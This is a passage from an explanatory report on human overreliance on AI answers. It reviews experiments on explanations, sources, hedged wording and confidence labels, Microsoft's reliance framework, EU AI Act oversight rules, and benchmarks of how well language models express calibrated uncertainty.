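When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they did not help people distinguish between them. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The increase alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was.

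The best format depends on how accurate the system is. Adding an explanation to the sources raised participants' accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other systems, sources alone would be better only if the system was wrong more than about 43% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, people who saw both would score about 74%, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. They might well trust such a system more after using it, but the study couldn't show this because Kim and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate Theta was or give them feedback.

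Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when people had sources but ignored them and 19.5% when there were none. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. All the sources were real and relevant. Fake or irrelevant links might do harm, because some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

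Contradictions in an explanation helped people catch errors. One wrong response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put roughly half of them in Brazil. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations did not. But only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest software that detects and highlights contradictions, though it would not help with a false answer that is consistent.

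### Microsoft's three design goals

A product team using the 2025 framework by Passi and colleagues first assesses what mistakes its product makes, what harm would follow if users accepted them, and which users are most at risk. To make the danger vivid, Microsoft suggests imagining the headline, such as a company losing millions after relying on faulty AI data. The team then designs for three goals:

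- Give users a realistic mental model of the system.
- Signal to users when they should verify an output.
- Make verification easier.

Each goal addresses a problem that Vorvoreanu described in her 2024 talk, drawing on internal Microsoft research. Most people, even advanced users, thought of generative AI as traditional web search. They were not inclined to verify its outputs, and many found verification difficult. The usual notice warns that AI content may be incorrect but not that it may be incomplete, so she doubted that it is enough. She also worried that citations make an answer look like a research paper and so discourage people from checking it.

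The evidence for the framework is indirect. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived the goals from barriers they had seen in multiple studies, and the experiments above support some of the individual techniques. But Microsoft's description of the framework reports no trial showing that teams that used it built products with less overreliance than teams that did not. Microsoft says that reducing overreliance "isn't a solved problem" and tells teams to test every remedy with users. The framework also covers only products that draw on a reliable data source, such as a company database or web search results. It excludes chatbots that answer from the model alone, whose users have less to check the answers against.

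### Human oversight in law

Overreliance matters for any law that depends on people to catch an AI system's errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system's output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act set most rules for high-risk systems to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

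Awareness of AI errors may not reduce overreliance much on its own. Vorvoreanu thought that people had learned from warning notices that AI content might be wrong but were still not inclined to check it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed with 68% of wrong answers even with the format that produced the least overreliance. They were online workers answering trivia questions with nothing at stake, and a trained recruiter might do much better. But a recruiter may also have hundreds of applications to review and no sources to check, because no document can prove who would have been good at the job.

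A firm could therefore have a person approve every decision and still catch few errors. Regulators could test for this by slipping cases with known errors into the overseer's normal work and counting how many she rejects. They would also need to count the correct recommendations she rejects, because otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

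## What happens when a model says it is not sure

An application that uses an LLM can include a number, a coloured mark or an opening such as "I'm not sure, but" to signal that an answer may be wrong. These signals help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones and users act on them.

### What a model's uncertainty measures

The easiest figure to obtain is the generation probability, which is how likely the model is to produce a particular piece of text. It differs from the probability that the text is true. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a model assigns 0.40 to "Canberra", 0.35 to "It's Canberra", 0.15 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.10 to "Sydney". The most likely reply has a probability of only 0.40, although the replies that name the right city total 0.90. Adding up the probabilities of replies with the same meaning gives a better measure,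 but it still shows only how consistently the model would give an answer, and a model that had picked up a common mistake in training could assign 0.90 to "Sydney".

When a model names a new variable in code, many names would work, so each has a low probability. A programmer who sees the name highlighted as uncertain may look for a bug that isn't there. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal, Liao, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether such highlights help.

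Researchers asked 30 employees of a large technology company to correct code that OpenAI's Codex model had written for three small tasks. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers would probably need to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had already asked six other programmers per task to fix the same code, and they highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. Both methods marked about the same amount of text.

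| Highlights | Average time | Automatic tests passed | Reached the 10-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 min | 38.3% | 70% |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.6 min | 30.0% | 70% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 min | 50.0% | 44% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the likely edits highlighted than with the low-probability tokens highlighted. The differences in tests passed were not significant, and highlighting low-probability tokens did not help on any measure. The likely-edit highlights drew on other people's fixes to the same code, which few products would have. The study therefore shows what good highlights could do, but not how to produce them for new code.

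In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people GPT-4o-mini's answers to medical questions, half of which were wrong. Shading each word by its generation probability raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0% but did not improve accuracy. Showing other participants a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, or a score for each step of the reasoning, did not improve accuracy either. People who saw scores for each step opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

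Users need a well-calibrated signal, meaning that how confident the system appears matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users find the wrong 30%. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) therefore also measure discriminability, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

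### The experiment with hedged answers

The 2024 study by Kim and colleagues tested what people do when a model expresses uncertainty in ordinary words. In September 2023, 404 online workers in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. They could use any resources, including web search.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups saw answers taken from Copilot in Bing in July 2023 but attributed to a fictional search engine, "AI system A". One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In another, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half opened with a general hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI system.

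The researchers chose the questions so that four of the system's answers were right and four were wrong. They placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

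The group without AI never saw the system's answers, so its 58.4% shows how often people reach the same answers on their own.

Kim and colleagues registered their main comparisons in advance, so these results are confirmatory. Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. They also reduced people's confidence in the system's answers, from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, and their willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91. General hedges changed agreement, accuracy and confidence in the same directions, but not significantly. Neither kind of hedge significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was.

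In an exploratory analysis that they had not registered, the researchers separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants answered correctly in each group.

| Group and type of answer | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| No hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
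| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between groups mean little. Within each group, a hedge helped people reject wrong answers more than it led them to reject right ones. People still accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with a hedge.

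Hedges seem to work partly by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the general group, participants spent 2.23 minutes on questions with hedged answers and 1.84 minutes on questions with unhedged ones. Most participants who explained the hedges thought the system had failed to find a good answer or the question was hard. A few thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human, and people who believe that have less reason to check the answer.

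### Does first-person wording work better?

Kim and colleagues concluded that first-person hedges have stronger effects than general ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. First-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges and general hedges mostly did not, which doesn't show that the two wordings differ from each other. When the researchers compared the wordings directly, they found a significant difference only in willingness to use the system (2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with general ones).

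Agreement fell more with hedging in the general group than in the first-person group. In the general group, it fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

One possible explanation is that first-person hedges made people warier of everything the system said, including its unhedged answers, while general hedges made them warier only of the hedged answers. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in both the general group and the group that saw no hedges. Participants' own explanations also fit, since 20.7% in the first-person group blamed the system's limitations for its uncertainty, compared with 7.4% in the general group. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation,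 and the gap could be chance.

If the explanation is right, the better wording depends on the system. When half the answers are wrong, it is useful for people to be wary of all of them. If a system is reliable and hedges mostly when it is wrong, designers would want people to doubt the hedged answers and accept the rest.

### Why people did best without AI

The group without AI had the highest accuracy, 74.2%, and also took less time per question than the group that saw unhedged answers (1.57 minutes, compared with 2.13). This is probably because people used the AI instead of web search, which was a better source. People without AI reported searching the web on 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for people who saw unhedged answers.

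This result depends on the system being wrong half the time. According to the exploratory figures, access to unhedged answers raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points when the system was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other systems, access would improve overall accuracy when the system was right more than about 75% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, people would score about 83% with access and 77% without it.

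The design has other limits. Each participant took part in a single session, so the experiment couldn't show whether people learn to ignore hedges that are unrelated to errors. The yes-or-no format leaves out tasks such as planning a trip or writing an article. The questions weren't about the participants' own health, and someone with worrying symptoms might check more carefully or accept a reassuring answer too readily. All the participants were in the United States and used English, and people elsewhere may read hedges differently.

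### When the signal matches the errors

Randomly placed hedges allow a fair test of wording, but they show little about what a well-calibrated signal could achieve. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues varied how closely confidence matched correctness. For each of 20 logic puzzles, 184 participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles.

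Seeing a confidence label raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched the advice (high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice), but by only 2 points when it didn't match. Every participant saw both kinds of label mixed together, with no indication of which to believe, so the result shows that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are accurate. The 20-point gain is also a rough upper limit, because the matching labels nearly revealed whether the advice was right, and no real model can identify its own errors that well.

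*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tests hedges placed with perfect accuracy and hedges placed using a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. When hedges appeared on all the incorrect turns of a conversation and no others, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct turns. When the model's estimate determined the placement, 69% of the hedged turns were incorrect. Acceptance of those incorrect turns fell less, from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of correct hedged turns fell from 87% to 49%. The drop for incorrect turns was not significant, so the test may have been too small to measure the benefit well. Even so, misplaced hedges could greatly reduce acceptance of correct turns.

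### How well models hedge today

In the study by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points when the model's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the answer was right. Roughly, then, such hedges would improve accuracy overall if more than about 26% of hedged answers were wrong. For general hedges, which raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, the threshold is about 43%.

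Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how five open-weight models hedge without being asked. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. If people reacted as they did in the 2024 experiment, these hedges would be useful, but 75.3% of wrong answers had none.

Half the questions in that study lacked a crucial detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named. The models asked for the detail or declined to answer on about a third of these questions, and guessed on the rest. Their wrong guesses included hedges about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions (27.3% and 22.3%, not a significant difference). A user who forgot to name the chief would usually get no hint that the model had assumed a particular one.

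Developers can improve hedging by asking for it. Tao and colleagues measured discriminability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. On a set of hard factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62% by default and 82% when told to hedge if unsure, while GPT-5 rose only from 50% to 53%. GPT-5 hedged better when it reasoned for longer before answering. Sadi and colleagues had turned their models' reasoning down or off, so their results may understate what those models can do.

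Asking a model to state its confidence as a number has mixed results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that when models had low accuracy on a hard ten-choice test, their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence implied by their generation probabilities. The generation probabilities were less misleading on this test, probably because each answer is a single letter and can't be worded in many ways.

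Stronger models do better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 four-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They scored the replies with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses at random and accurately states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

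Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. If two models always state their actual accuracy as their confidence, both are perfectly calibrated, but one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.09 and one that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. The comparison with people is also based on only one person.

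### What people take confidence to mean

A well-calibrated number can still mislead someone who misunderstands it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the label would discourage her from checking it herself, which designers hope labels will encourage.

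The researchers, several of whom worked at Meta, then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and answers marked low confidence at 3.62. The gap is small, and people judged even the answers marked low confidence to be more accurate than not. Participants only judged a screenshot, though, and people who had to act on the answer might have taken the warning more seriously.

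After participants learned whether the answer was right, the level of confidence they had been shown made a significant difference to their trust, but the type of indicator did not. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards caution, since users forgive a needless warning more easily than a confident mistake. However, hedging on right answers would also lead people to reject them.
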